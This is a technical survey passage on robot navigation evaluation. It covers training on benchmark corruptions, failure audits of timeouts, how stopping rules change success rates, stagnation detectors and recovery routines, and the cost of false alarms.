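Chattopadhyay and colleagues recommend keeping the benchmark's corruptions out of training, so that they remain "unseen". In their tests, spatter lowered success at reaching coordinates to 33.6%. A policy trained on randomly cropped, shifted and recoloured images did worse, at 23.9%. Fine-tuning directly on spatter, with rewards, raised success to 91.8% after about 166,000 steps, less than 0.3% of the original training. If two groups reported 24% and 92% without describing their training, readers could mistake the effect of practice on the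 test corruption for a better navigation method.

Keeping faults out of training makes the benchmark a test of generalisation. A robot will eventually meet faults that its developers never listed, and success on a fault seen in training is weak evidence that it will handle those. However, not every fault in the benchmark is entirely new to the policies. They trained with motion errors of 5 mm and 0.5°, and the benchmark's random motion error is the same kind of noise with a standard deviation twenty times larger.

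Developers preparing a particular robot have good reason to train on its faults. If they know that its camera data arrive up to 0.1 s late, training without that delay leaves the robot less prepared. Their test should cover the same range, because the robot will encounter it in use. But a worn motor or a different detector may cause disturbances outside the measured range.

Training on the test disturbance doesn't always help, even within that range. *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* trained policies to balance a pole on a cart at several noise levels, then tested them at several noise levels. Policies trained with little or no noise almost always did best, even in noisy tests. The main exception was that training with outside pushes helped slightly when the test pushes were also strong. Together with the failures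 on office photographs and with the convolutional network, these results are a reason to compare every noise-trained policy with one trained without noise.

A study can use both approaches, since they serve different purposes. A developer could train on measured faults and report success separately for episodes without faults, faults within the trained range, stronger versions of those faults, and a kind of fault absent from training. For the *NavRL++* policy, that could mean testing input delays of up to 0.1 s, then 0.2 s, and finally a motor that cannot turn the robot to one side.

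## Failure audits: what lies behind a timeout

A robot that can no longer turn right may spend 300 steps making long detours or standing still, and a results table records a timeout either way. In a failure audit, researchers try to tell such cases apart by replaying each failed episode from its log or video and assigning it a cause.

### How an audit works

An audit first removes runs that give no information about the policy. *I2O2I-Nav* (2026), a benchmark for trips out of one building and into another, separates simulator and communication errors from navigation failures and repeats the affected runs. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, counted seven simulator crashes as timeouts. Seven crashes hardly matter among 2,309 episodes, but they would matter in a test of 50.

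The benchmark's labels can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues found episodes that counted as failures because the robot had stopped at a couch that the annotators had labeled a "sofa". Other episodes had missing or incorrect object labels, and removing those episodes cut one test set by 23%. A scripted expert succeeded in 72% of the original episodes under the official rules and in 96% of the cleaned set under corrected rules. Most of its official failures were therefore due to faulty labels or rules.

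The audit then records how each remaining episode ended and, separately, why. *Embodied First Exam* (2026), which tests AI agents on several robot bodies, doesn't accept a time limit as a cause. It requires each label to identify what was going wrong when the attempt ended, with a video timestamp or log entry as evidence. Because of these requirements, 47% of the analysed failures could be labelled no more specifically than "Control".

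*AgenticJevNav* (2026) describes the categories for its 16 failures in 60 trials as recorded outcomes, not established causes. In three of the failures, the robot announced that it had arrived when it was 1.828 to 1.830 m from the target, outside the 1.6 m limit. Such similar distances still suggest a systematic error in how close the robot tries to get.

Finally, the audit counts each cause in two ways, linked by

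share of all episodes = share of failures × (1 − success rate).

A cause behind half of all failures affects 30% of episodes if the success rate is 40%, but only 5% if it is 90%.

A replay can show whether the robot moved, whether the target came into view and how close the robot got, but often not why it failed to arrive. *Anytime-Valid Sequential Verification for Sensing-Efficient Robot Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (Korchi and Waga, 2026) replays two maze missions in which one version of the planner used all 512 permitted moves, while another version had arrived in 118 and 53. The paths separated after 20 moves in one maze and two in the other, but the replays did not isolate a single step that caused the later detours.

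Repeating a scenario shows whether a failure was due to chance. *RoboVAST* (2026), a system for large-scale robot testing, ran each scenario 20 times. In its safety tests, 94% of the failed runs came from scenarios that failed all 20 times. In its robustness tests, which added sensor dropout and noise, the figure was 33%. A single failed run under noise may therefore be due to chance alone.

### Where the labelling rule decides the answer

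Suppose a robot is searching for a couch. The couch comes into view at step 100, but the robot doesn't recognise it. At step 140, the robot passes within 20 cm of the couch. It then gets stuck in a narrow passage 4 m away and stays there until time runs out at step 500.

Researchers have used very different rules for such episodes:

- *GoalVLM* (2026) looks only at the final distance to the goal. It assigns anything beyond 3 m to exploration, 1.5 to 3 m to detection or localisation, and less than 1.5 m to approach or stopping.
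- *GG-Nav* (2026) goes through five stages in order (exploration, grounding, tracking, reaching, stopping) and blames the first one that failed. Exploration fails if the target never enters the camera's view, and grounding fails if it does but the model never identifies it.
- Padilla-Cerdio, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *OpenFrontier*, combine a vision-language model that chooses where to explore with a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning. They label a timeout "robot stuck" if the robot had detected the target, and "maximum step limit" if it had not.
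- *AnyImageNav* (2026), which searches for the place shown in a photograph, has one category for robots trapped in narrow passages and another for robots that run out of steps without finding a convincing match.

| Rule | Label for the couch episode |
|---|---|
| *GoalVLM* | exploration failure |
| *GG-Nav* | grounding failure |
| Padilla-Cerdio and colleagues | maximum step limit |
| *AnyImageNav* | fits both "agent stuck" and "goal not found" |
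| *Embodied First Exam* | the robot being wedged in the passage |

The *GoalVLM* label is the least helpful, since the robot's exploration had already brought it to the couch. The other labels are accurate but suggest different fixes. A better object detector might have ended the episode at step 140, and a better driving policy might have freed the robot afterwards.

Some categories also combine episodes that ended in different ways. In *CovNav* (2026), "perception failures" make up 45% to 52% of failures, but these include both missed objects, which lead to timeouts, and lookalikes, which lead to premature stops. *A Deployable Embodied Vision-Language Navigation System with Hierarchical Cognition and Context-Aware Exploration* (2026) has a "stepout" category for episodes that exceed 200 steps and a separate one for targets on another floor, which the system could not reach because its flat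 map can't handle a change of floor. The other-floor category accounts for 13.9% of all episodes on one dataset and 18.5% on another. Some of those episodes presumably also ran out of steps, in which case "stepout" undercounts the timeouts.

Several reviewers can check whether a rule is clear enough to apply. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), three reviewers independently assigned 30 failed episodes to planning, navigation or object handling, and all three agreed on 26. Such agreement shows that people apply the rule in the same way, but not that the rule finds the right cause. For example, reviewers with a tape measure would agree on the *GoalVLM* label for the couch even if it named the wrong cause.

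### Agents that had learned to slide along walls

Changing one condition and repeating the test gives better evidence about causes than labels do. Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025) did this in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* with the sliding setting in Habitat, a widely used navigation simulator. By default, a robot that drives into a wall at an angle slides along it. With sliding turned off, the robot stops, which is closer to what a real robot does.

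A 25 cm forward command at 30° to a wall moves the robot about 22 cm along the wall if sliding is on, but does not move it at all if sliding is off. A robot trained with sliding therefore has little reason to learn to turn away from walls.

Monaci and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two agents to find the place shown in a photograph. They examined 994 test episodes with sliding disabled and a limit of 1,000 steps. An agent succeeded only if it stopped within 1 m of the goal, so each failure was either a timeout or a stop in the wrong place. One agent used a small image network trained from scratch, while the other, DEBiT, used a large one pretrained to estimate the camera's position relative to the photograph.

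| Sliding during training | Small network, success | DEBiT, success |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 31.7% | 81.7% |
| On | 54.6% | 59.5% |
| On, then further training with it off | 65.7% | 79.6% |

The small-network agent trained with sliding succeeded in 83.6% of episodes when the test also allowed sliding. Turning sliding off in the test lowered the success rate by 29 points and left about 450 failures, mostly timeouts. In most of these timeouts, the robot was stuck far from the goal. Monaci and colleagues think this probably happened because the agent had learned to slide. The DEBiT results support this explanation, because the same design scored 22 points lower when it was trained with sliding and nothing else changed.

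The agent trained without sliding from the start did worst, but it usually failed by stopping too early. Monaci and colleagues confirmed that it kept getting stuck during training. They suggest that it therefore rarely saw a goal up close and never learned to navigate the last few metres. If so, trouble with walls caused timeouts in one agent and early stops in another, and counting timeouts would miss the early stops.

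Five of the six published codebases checked had sliding turned off. The exception was FGPrompt, a small-network method with a reported success rate of 92%. This setting is worth checking first in a timeout audit because changing it takes one line of configuration.

### A policy that searched in the wrong places

The timeouts in another audit had less to do with walls. In *VLD*, Milikic, Patel and Frey (2025) trained a reinforcement-learning policy to reach a goal using a single number, its distance from the goal. In training, the simulator supplied the true distance with realistic errors added. In the image-goal test, a separate network estimated the distance by comparing the camera's view with a photograph of the goal.

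The policy succeeded in 58.7% of episodes in HM3D buildings and 76.2% in Gibson buildings. The audit reports causes as shares of failures, which the formula above converts to shares of all episodes:

| Label | HM3D, failures | HM3D, all episodes | Gibson, failures | Gibson, all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 71% | 29.3% | 62% | 14.8% |
| Stop at a similar-looking place | 28% | 11.6% | 29% | 6.9% |
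| Uninformative photograph | 1% | 0.4% | 9% | 2.1% |

As shares of failures, the two timeout figures look alike. As shares of all episodes, timeouts were twice as common in HM3D.

Milikic and colleagues report that in runs that timed out, the robot typically kept exploring areas that looked right but were in the wrong part of the building. They suggest giving the robot an explicit memory of the places it has visited.

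Their other results make it possible to estimate the minimum share of timeouts that came from poor information about the goal. With the simulator's noisy distances, the same policy failed in only 9.8% of HM3D episodes. Even if all of those episodes also timed out in the image test, the remaining 19.5 of the 29.3 percentage points of timeouts, about two-thirds, came from episodes that the policy could finish with better distances. In Gibson, the minimum is 7.0 of 14.8 points. These estimates assume that both tests used the same episodes.

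The audit doesn't show how many of these robots would have arrived with more time. Some may have been searching slowly but usefully, and others may have been revisiting the same rooms. On Gibson routes of at least 50 steps, success fell to 53%, which fits either explanation.

### Reaching the goal without stopping

Liu and colleagues checked their recorded paths and found that most timed-out robots had already been at the goal, so a timeout does not necessarily mean that the robot never found its target. *Dual-Layer Semantic-Spatial Belief Mapping for Aerial Object Goal Navigation*, by contrast, interprets its step-limit episodes roughly as cases in which the drone had not sufficiently discovered or verified the target.

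Their imitation-trained policy came within 0.25 m of its goal in 76% of episodes but succeeded in only 52%. They trained the same vision-language model again with an extra input, a short text taken from the simulator's annotations, and ran both versions on the same 3,000 episodes. The text listed the objects in view and, when the goal was visible, its distance. It gave no coordinates, so the robot still had to search.

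| Outcome | Images only | Images and true text |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal and stopped there | 1,569 | 2,679 |
| Reached the goal, then stopped elsewhere | 183 | 0 |
| Reached the goal, then timed out | 536 | 139 |
| Never reached it, stopped elsewhere | 507 | 0 |
| Never reached it, timed out | 205 | 182 |

With images only, 536 of the 741 timeouts (72%) came after the robot had been within 0.25 m of the goal. A higher step limit would probably have prevented few of them, because the robot had already failed to recognise the goal.

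The true text raised success to 89%. It removed 580 failures in which the robot had reached the goal and 530 in which it never had. The text signalled when to stop at a goal the robot had found. The second group shows that it also kept the robot from stopping at the wrong object, which left time to keep searching.

This comparison also shows that percentages of failures can mislead on their own. The text cut timeouts from 741 to 321, but their share of failures rose from 52% to 100% because no other failures remained.

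On the cleaned episodes, a policy without the text succeeded in 63.6% and one with the true text in 91.6%, so mislabelled objects cannot account for the whole gain. A real robot has no annotations. When a second network predicted the text from camera images, success was 69.6%, so most of the possible gain still depends on better perception.

Liu and colleagues tested their robot with sliding enabled, so their audit may miss cases where the robot would otherwise have become stuck against a wall. Perception could account for a smaller share of failures in a stricter simulator.

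### One path, two stopping rules

Whether a robot that passes its goal has failed at all depends on the stopping rule. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *NavArena*, built a benchmark from 3D scans and scored object search under two rules, both with a success region of 1 m around the target:

- **Distance rule.** The episode succeeds as soon as the robot enters the region. A "stop" action uses up a step but has no other effect.
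- **Explicit-stop rule.** The robot must select "stop" inside the region. Selecting it anywhere else ends the episode as a failure.

Suppose a robot passes 0.8 m from a chair at step 90 and drives on until its budget runs out. It succeeds at step 90 under the distance rule but times out under the explicit-stop rule. If it had also selected "stop" in the hallway at step 60, it would still succeed at step 90 under the distance rule, but the explicit-stop rule would record a wrong stop at step 60.

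Wang and colleagues ran three policies on 600 episodes under each rule. One of them, PoliFormer, was trained with reinforcement learning, and the other two build on vision-language models.

| Policy | Distance rule | Explicit-stop rule |
|---|---|---|
| Uni-NaVid | 37.4% | 3.6% |
| PoliFormer | 31.0% | 3.3% |
| OmniNav | 12.9% | 4.8% |

OmniNav moved from last place to first under the explicit-stop rule. It leads Uni-NaVid by only about seven episodes, too few to show that it is better, but Uni-NaVid no longer has its large advantage.

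These rates don't show whether the policies passed the target without stopping or had already stopped somewhere else. The two faults need different fixes, and only the logged actions can be used to tell them apart. The distance rule also measures a straight line and doesn't require the target to be visible, so a robot on the other side of a thin wall could wrongly count as successful.

The size of the success region also affects whether an episode counts as a failure. In *Ask to Evolve* (2026), the robot had identified the right object in every recorded failure but had stopped too far away. In one case it stopped 0.73 m from a bookcase when the limit was 0.25 m. With a 1 m limit, that episode would have been a success.

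### No collisions, but no arrivals

Some robots fail to finish because they stop on purpose. Korchi and Waga used simulated grid maps to study a planner with a safety check, not a learned policy. Before each move, the robot scans the cells it is about to enter and waits until it has enough evidence that they are free.

Each scan gives every visible cell a reading Z that averages +1 if the cell is occupied and −1 if it is free, with random noise of standard deviation σ. The robot adds up the evidence

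E = Σ 2Z/σ²

and accepts a cell as free once E falls to −ln(N/δ), where N is the number of cells on the map and δ = 0.05. If the noise behaves as assumed, this keeps the chance of a collision during an episode at or below 5%. If the robot has taken 32 scans in one place and still can't confirm the next move, it gives up.

In the main test, with noise up to σ = 1.2, the planner completed all 324 missions without a collision. Korchi and Waga then ran two stress tests with 54 scenarios each. One raised the noise to σ = 1.5, and the other gave each cell a persistent bias, an error that stays the same from scan to scan. For comparison, they tested a simpler planner that takes four scans at every position and has no safety check.

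| Sensor fault | Planner | Arrived | Collided | Gave up on checking | Found no route | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger noise | with safety check | 40 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Stronger noise | four scans | 54 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Persistent bias | with safety check | 0 | 0 | 52 | 2 | 0 |
| Persistent bias | four scans | 30 | 7 | 0 | 14 | 3 |

The formula explains the 14 unfinished missions. On a map of 512 × 512 cells, E must fall to about −15.5. Each scan of a free cell lowers E by 2/σ² on average, so a cell needs about 3 scans at σ = 0.6 and about 17 at σ = 1.5. By chance, some cells need more scans than the robot is allowed to take.

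Persistent bias is worse because averaging more scans doesn't remove it. If half of the noise variance stays fixed for each cell, about one free cell in eight will look occupied on average, however often the robot scans it. The bias also violates the assumption behind the 5% limit, so the robot avoided collisions in that test more because it stood still than because of the guarantee.

Collision rate alone would rank the safety check first or tied for first in both tests. Under stronger noise, neither the safety check nor the simpler planner had a collision, but the simpler planner had the higher completion rate, finishing every mission. Under persistent bias, the safety check completed no missions and had no collisions, while the simpler planner completed 30 missions and had seven collisions. Counting only arrivals and collisions, the simpler planner is the better choice under bias unless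 avoiding one collision matters more than completing about four missions.

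## Detectors of stagnation on running robots

A robot that recognises stagnation while it is still driving has time to try something else, whereas an audit explains a failed episode only after it has ended. Most detectors compute one or two quantities from the robot's recent motion and raise an alarm when they cross a threshold. These detectors differ in how they define progress, and each one misses some kind of stagnation.

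### Distance covered in a time window

Nav2, the navigation package of the Robot Operating System (ROS), measures how far the robot has moved from a stored baseline position. According to ROS's *Class SimpleProgressChecker*, if this distance exceeds a set radius, the robot passes the check and its current position becomes the new baseline. If the robot stays within the radius for longer than a set time, Nav2 reports a failure to make progress.

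The radius and the time allowance together imply a minimum average speed. With 0.5 m and 10 s, for example, it is 5 cm/s, so a robot that drives correctly but more slowly triggers a false alarm. *Configuring the progress checker in Navigation2*, a forum thread by ninamwa (2020), describes navigation that worked until the user set a very low speed, then failed for lack of progress. According to the Nav2 documentation quoted in the thread, slow robots need a longer time allowance. A shorter allowance speeds up recovery but may leave too little time to manoeuvre when the surroundings are changing.

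Long turns on the spot can also cause false alarms. ROS's *Class PoseProgressChecker* describes a variant that also counts a large enough change of angle as progress, but this variant never raises an alarm for a robot that spins forever.

*ClipRover* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) detects stagnation by adding up the distance travelled instead of measuring from a baseline. Its wheeled robot explores using a pretrained vision-language model, without a policy trained for navigation. The software flags the robot as trapped if it travels less than 0.2 m in 5 s, an empirically set threshold, or if a proximity switch keeps it halted for a specified time.

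Because the rule adds up distance, it can easily miss a robot that is rocking in place. Moving 5 cm forward and 5 cm back twice counts as 0.2 m of travel. ClipRover's odometer also relies on data from the motor controller, so wheels spinning against an obstacle would probably register as travel.

### Commanded motion against measured motion

A robot may stand still for a good reason, such as letting someone pass. Číhala, Sarga and colleagues (2026), in *Mapless, Stabilizing, and Anti-Stuck Flipper Control for Articulated Tracked Robots*, therefore raise an alarm only if the robot should be moving. Their robot drives on four tracked flippers, which it can tilt to climb obstacles, and its controller is hand-designed. It counts as stuck if

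|commanded speed| > 0.1 m/s and m < 2 mm,

where m is the standard deviation of √(x² + y²), the robot's horizontal distance from the origin of its coordinate system, over the last 0.5 s. The position comes from matching successive lidar scans, so slipping tracks don't look like movement.

If the robot moves directly away from the origin at a steady speed v, m equals 0.5v/√12. The 2 mm threshold thus corresponds to a speed of about 1.4 cm/s, and the rule can detect a pinned robot within half a second.

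The formula fails when a robot moves at right angles to the line from the origin, because its distance from the origin hardly changes. If the robot drives at 0.25 m/s in a straight line that passes 10 m from the origin, m stays below 2 mm for about 4 s around the closest point, and the rule reports the moving robot as stuck. Computing the spread of x and y separately would remove the problem. The problem probably mattered little in the tests, where the robot drove along a straight course.

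*CARE* (Liu, Shen et al., 2026) uses a counter to filter out brief slowdowns. The robot carries a load while following a person, using a policy trained by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. A control step counts as "low mobility" if any of three conditions holds, based on how far the robot lags behind the person, how it is approaching, and whether it is moving slowly near an obstacle. The alarm triggers after eight such steps in a row, or 0.4 s at 20 steps per second.

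How well a counter works depends on whether the errors are independent. If noise makes a healthy step look like low mobility 20% of the time, independently at each step, eight such steps in a row occur about once in seven hours. At 50%, they occur about twice a minute. But a robot that slows down for a tight corner produces many low-mobility steps in a row, and an eight-step (0.4 s) counter does little to filter those out.

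### The shape of the path and the approach to the goal

A robot driving in circles moves as commanded and covers plenty of ground. To catch it, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DORAEMON*, compute two ratios over a sliding window of steps. Their agent searches for objects with a vision-language model and has no training for navigation. With p for position and θ for heading,

η = ‖p_T − p₀‖ / Σ ‖p_t − p_{t−1}‖,

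ρ = Σ |θ_t − θ_{t−1}| / Σ ‖p_t − p_{t−1}‖.

The first ratio, η, is net displacement divided by path length, so it is 1 on a straight line and 0 on a closed loop. The second, ρ, is the amount of turning per metre. A low η and a high ρ each add a weight to a score, and the detector raises an alarm if the score stays above a threshold for several consecutive windows.

Another approach is to check whether the robot is getting closer to its goal, regardless of its path. The "failure to progress" measure in the *Principles and Guidelines* works this way. It requires a goal with a known position, so it doesn't suit a robot still searching for a couch.

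### Three rules on three trajectories

The following invented example compares a displacement rule, a path-shape rule and an approach rule. In each case, the policy commands motion at 0.3 m/s:

- **Pinned:** the robot pushes against a wall and doesn't move.
- **Circling:** it drives around a circle 1 m in diameter, completing a lap every 10.5 s.
- **Detour:** the goal is 1 m away on the other side of a wall. The robot correctly drives 6 m along the wall, 1 m around its end and 6 m back.

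The displacement rule requires the robot to move 0.5 m from its baseline within 10 s. The path-shape rule uses a 10 s window and raises an alarm if η stays below 0.4 or ρ stays above 90° per metre for 3 s. The approach rule allows 20 s without a new minimum in the straight-line distance to the goal.

| Trajectory | Displacement | Path shape | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned | alarm after 10 s | undefined with perfect sensors | alarm after 20 s |
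| Circling | **missed** | alarm after 13 s | alarm after 20–31 s |
| Detour | no alarm | no alarm | **false alarm** after about 20 s |

The displacement rule misses the circling robot because the robot is 0.5 m from its baseline after a sixth of a lap, at which point the baseline moves to the robot's position and the timer restarts. The rule misses a robot on any circle more than 0.5 m in diameter for the same reason.

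The path-shape rule detects the circle, but η depends on the window length. Over 10 s, the robot completes nearly a full lap and η is 0.05. Over 5 s, it completes just under half a lap and η is 0.66, which looks like normal progress. Turning per metre is 115° for any window, so the two ratios together are more reliable than η alone.

The detour comes close to triggering the path-shape rule. As the robot rounds the end of the wall, it drives 3 m within the window but finishes only 1 m from its position at the start of the window, so η falls to 0.33. Ignoring the time spent turning, we find that η stays below 0.4 for 2.2 s, so the alarm does not fire because the rule requires 3 s.

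The approach rule fails on the detour because the straight-line distance rises from 1 m to 6.1 m and doesn't fall below 1 m until 40 s have passed. A 45 s limit would work for this wall but not for one twice as long.

For a pinned robot with perfect sensors, both path-shape ratios are zero divided by zero, so the software must handle that case separately. The rule that compares commanded and measured motion would detect the pinned robot in half a second but would normally miss the circling one.

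Using the displacement and path-shape rules together would cover all three cases but miss larger loops. On a circle 5 m across, η over 10 s is 0.94 and the robot turns only 23° per metre. Outdoors, loops can be even larger. According to *WildOS* (Shah, Patel and colleagues, 2026), vision-based methods that keep no record of explored areas frequently oscillate or search the same ground again. Detecting this behaviour requires a longer window or a record of visited places.

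### When noise looks like movement

Sensor noise affects these rules in different ways. Suppose the pinned robot reads its position ten times a second, with an independent error of standard deviation σ = 1 cm along each axis. Two successive readings then differ by σ√π, or about 1.8 cm, on average.

Over 5 s these false movements add up to 0.89 m, far above ClipRover's 0.2 m threshold, so a rule that adds up distance would miss the pinned robot. Errors of only σ = 2.3 mm would be enough to bring the total to the threshold. Taking one reading per second would reduce the false distance at σ = 1 cm to 9 cm, and the rule would then detect the pinned robot.

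The tracked robot's rule would also miss the stall, because m would be about 1 cm instead of less than 2 mm. The errors would hardly affect Nav2's rule, because they stay well within a radius of 0.5 m. Noise would help the path-shape rule detect the stall, because it changes η from undefined to about 0.01, which triggers the alarm.

Noise can also cause false alarms. If heading readings have an error of 1°, ten readings a second add about 113° of apparent turning in 10 s. A robot that drives 3 m in that time appears to turn 38° per metre, which is harmless, but one that drives only 1 m appears to turn 113° per metre, almost the same as the circling robot.

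Motion faults can also hide stagnation. The strongest current in *Knocked Off Course* moved robots 9 cm per step, so a robot that had stopped driving would drift out of a 0.5 m radius in six steps. A detector therefore needs testing under the same disturbances as the policy.

### Learned estimates of progress

A learned value function estimates how well a run is going, so it could detect progress even on a detour that takes the robot away from its goal. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a detector for a robot arm that learns by reinforcement learning while a person stands by to take over.

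They argue against an alarm that sounds whenever the value is low, because an arm often passes through low-value states while it makes contact, aligns a part or adjusts its grip. In navigation, a low value also can't separate a long trip from an impossible one. Their detector looks at the trend instead. With V_t as the estimated value and ΔV_t as its latest change, the risk is

R_t = (1 − V_t) · Σ γ_rⁱ (ε − ΔV_{t−i}), summed over the last K steps (i = 0 to K − 1).

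Here ε is the expected gain per step, and γ_r < 1 gives older steps less weight. A network learns to predict R_t, and the system takes over from the policy when a score based on that prediction passes a fixed threshold.

For example, with K = 5, γ_r = 0.9 and ε = 0.02, a run whose value is only 0.2 but rises by 0.02 per step has a risk of 0. A run stuck at the higher value of 0.6 has a risk of 0.033.

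The factor (1 − V_t) reduces the risk near the end of a task, so a run stuck at V_t = 0.95 has a risk of only 0.004. This could be a weakness for navigation tasks, because most timeouts in the *StopWatch* audit came after the robot had reached its goal, where this formula would give little weight to stagnation.

A fixed ε also works poorly with discounted values, which barely change from step to step when the goal is far away, so a distant robot making perfect progress would seem to stagnate. The logarithm of the value is a better quantity to monitor because, with γ = 0.99, it rises by 0.01 per step at any distance. Deng and colleagues partly avoid the problem by training their value function to follow progress through the task.

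They tested the system on five tasks, including inserting a memory module and folding a towel:

| Training method | Success after training | Steps controlled by a person during training |
|---|---|---|
| Human intervention only | 81% | 34.3% |
| With an earlier failure predictor and recovery method | 77% | 24.6% |
| With UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% |

The drop in human work is large, but the gain in success is less certain because each rate comes from 100 episodes and the 7-point gap is only about 1.4 standard errors. The comparison also tests detection and recovery together, so it doesn't show how accurate the alarms were.

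### Planners that keep predicting progress

A learned signal can be wrong in exactly the situations where a detector needs it. *Stuck in Place* (Lee, Lee and Choi, 2026) studies planners built on JEPA world models, which learn to predict how an encoded image will change after an action. The planner receives a picture of the goal and searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted result resembles it. It carries out the first few actions, takes a new image and plans again. The model learns from recorded motion without rewards, so the planner is not a reinforcement-learning policy.

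In the main tests, a simulated agent had to push a block into position within 30 planning steps. Lee and colleagues called an episode stalled if the block moved less than 5 pixels and rotated less than 5° between steps 20 and 30. In four settings they examined closely, at least 97% of failures were stalls. The model kept predicting progress in these episodes, but the actual progress was zero. For one block shape, the model predicted a gain of 0.030 from a single round of actions, which is more than the median final distance from the goal in successful episodes (0.021 on the same scale).

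The stalls persisted because the planner's actions moved the agent out and back, leaving the scene unchanged. The planner started each search from its previous plan, so it found nearly the same plan again. A detector that relied on predicted progress would never have triggered. Comparing the predicted gain with the measured gain after each round would have revealed the error.

Watching the agent's movement would have caught only some of the stalls. In the four settings, the agent was idle in 69% to 96% of the failures. With a planner that samples new plans at random, no agent was idle, but in three of the settings the block still stayed in place in 90% to 99% of failures. A detector has to measure what the task is meant to change, which in navigation is progress towards the goal or through unexplored space.

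It is unclear how far these findings apply to navigation. Lee and colleagues also tested a maze, where idle failures had a different cause. The planner got stuck in a local minimum, a position from which every small change of plan looked worse. A reinforcement-learning policy can still fall into a similar loop. If it has no memory and always picks its most likely action, it repeats that action for as long as its observation stays the same.

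### What the robot does after an alarm

The simplest response to stagnation is to briefly change how the robot moves. *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an object-search system with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The system counts how often the robot is blocked at close range. Once the count reaches a threshold, an "untrapping helper" alternates turns with forward moves.

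DORAEMON chooses a manoeuvre to suit the surroundings. In a dead end, the robot turns nearly 180°. In a narrow passage, it takes a small step back and then turns in a random direction. If the surroundings are ambiguous, it tries to move at right angles to the directions that worked recently.

To recover, ClipRover makes a full turn, scores how passable each direction looks and favours directions that differ from its original heading. The turn could trigger the stagnation detector again, because a robot that takes more than 5 s to turn on the spot moves less than 0.2 m in that time. The detector therefore has to pause during the manoeuvre.

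A robot can also stay stuck while trying to recover. Číhala and colleagues' tracked robot pushes its flippers down to lift its body off an obstacle. If it is still stuck after 8 s, it raises the flippers for 2.5 s before trying again. Without this timer, it could stay in place indefinitely with its flippers fully lowered.

Other systems change the source of the commands. In CARE, a classical planner called the dynamic window approach proposes motions in place of the learned policy until the robot is moving properly again. Lee and colleagues tried two remedies, starting every new search from a random plan and storing the model's recent prediction errors so that a failed plan no longer looked promising. Both run continuously, so they don't need an alarm to trigger them.

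The robot may also have to correct its map. Wang and colleagues' system clears the map if the robot spends too long in a region that suggests a staircase, because a flat map would otherwise mix two floors.

Finally, a robot can abandon an intermediate destination, which is a less serious step than declaring the target absent. *PIGEON* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) limits the number of steps that an object-search robot may spend on one waypoint. When the robot exceeds the limit, the system gives a vision-language model earlier images of the area and a map showing where the robot has lingered. If the model answers that further travel is unnecessary, or if too few images cover the waypoint, the system marks the surrounding area as impassable. This can end a long series of failed approaches, but a wrong decision could close off the area that contains the target.

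### How much recovery helps

An ablation removes one component of a system and repeats the test. The following ablations measure the effect of recovery on success:

| System and test | Component removed | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (CARE), person's route blocked for the robot | takeover by classical planner | 96.3% | 98.3% |
| Wang and colleagues, HM3D buildings, 500 steps | untrapping helper | 51.6% | 55.4% |
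| The same, shorter budget | untrapping helper | 42.7% | 42.5% |
| Gu and colleagues (DORAEMON), 100 episodes | stuck detection, escapes and fine positioning | 60% | 61% |

The CARE result amounts to six more successes in 300 episodes. The person's average waiting time fell more clearly, from 1.7 s to 0.4 s. When the robot could follow the person's route, it succeeded in every episode with or without recovery, so the benefit depends on how often a test makes the robot stagnate.

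The untrapping helper raised success only when the robot had enough steps to use it. The stricter test allowed 5 × (D/d + 360°/θ) steps, where D is the distance to the goal, d the length of a step and θ the angle of a turn. With 25 cm steps and 30° turns, that is 160 steps for a goal 5 m away. Wang and colleagues suggest that longer routes have more places to get trapped. Another likely reason is that escaping uses steps, which matters more when few are available.

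The pattern was similar in Gibson, another set of buildings, where the helper raised success from 81.3% to 84.4% with a 500-step limit but only from 69.1% to 69.6% with the shorter limit.

Wang and colleagues' rule for intermediate destinations showed the opposite pattern. Their robot keeps its current destination until it arrives or has failed to reach it for a long time. In the HM3D buildings, this raised success by 1.1 points with 500 steps and by 3.4 points with the shorter budget. The rule saves steps by preventing the robot from changing direction too often, so it helps most when steps are scarce.

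DORAEMON's one-point gain comes from a single episode and could easily be due to chance. In the same ablation, an index of repeated exploration fell from 54.9% to 48.8%, which suggests that the robot searched more efficiently. Removing stagnation detection hurt PIGEON's performance more in MP3D's large buildings than in HM3D's smaller ones.

In the tracked-robot study, the anti-stuck routine was active for between 0% and 12.2% of the distance over simulated obstacles among five controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which indicates how often learned policies needed help. The study can't show how much recovery adds to success, because the same routine freed every controller that stalled and all of them completed the course.

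When a recovery routine takes over, the success rate measures the policy and the routine together. Also reporting the rate with recovery switched off shows how well the policy performs by itself.

### False alarms, delay and the cost of each mistake

These ablations do not show how accurate the detectors are. Liu and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Číhala and colleagues fixed their thresholds and measured the outcomes of whole runs, but they do not report how many alarms were false or how long a robot had been stuck before the alarm. Zhang and colleagues describe their threshold only as empirical, and Nav2 lets the user set the threshold. *Stuck in Place* comes closest to measuring missed stalls, by comparing idle agents with stalled blocks.

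False alarms can outnumber correct ones when stagnation is rare. Wang and colleagues examined 1,000 episodes by hand and found 17 failures in which the robot had become trapped. A detector that caught 95% of such cases and raised a false alarm in 5% of the other episodes would produce about 16 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so about three in four alarms would be wrong.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the response. Let p be the probability that the robot is stuck, C_false the cost of responding when it isn't, and C_miss the cost of doing nothing when it is. Responding is better on average if

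p · C_miss > (1 − p) · C_false, or p > C_false/(C_false + C_miss).

If an unnecessary escape turn wastes 10 steps and a missed stall wastes the remaining 300, the robot should make the turn as soon as the probability that it has stalled exceeds 3.2%. With only 15 steps left, the threshold rises to 40%.

A failure predictor can take these costs into account during training. With y = 1 for a run that stagnates and y = 0 for one that doesn't, a common choice is the weighted loss

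L = −C_miss · y · ln p̂ − C_false · (1 − y) · ln(1 − p̂).

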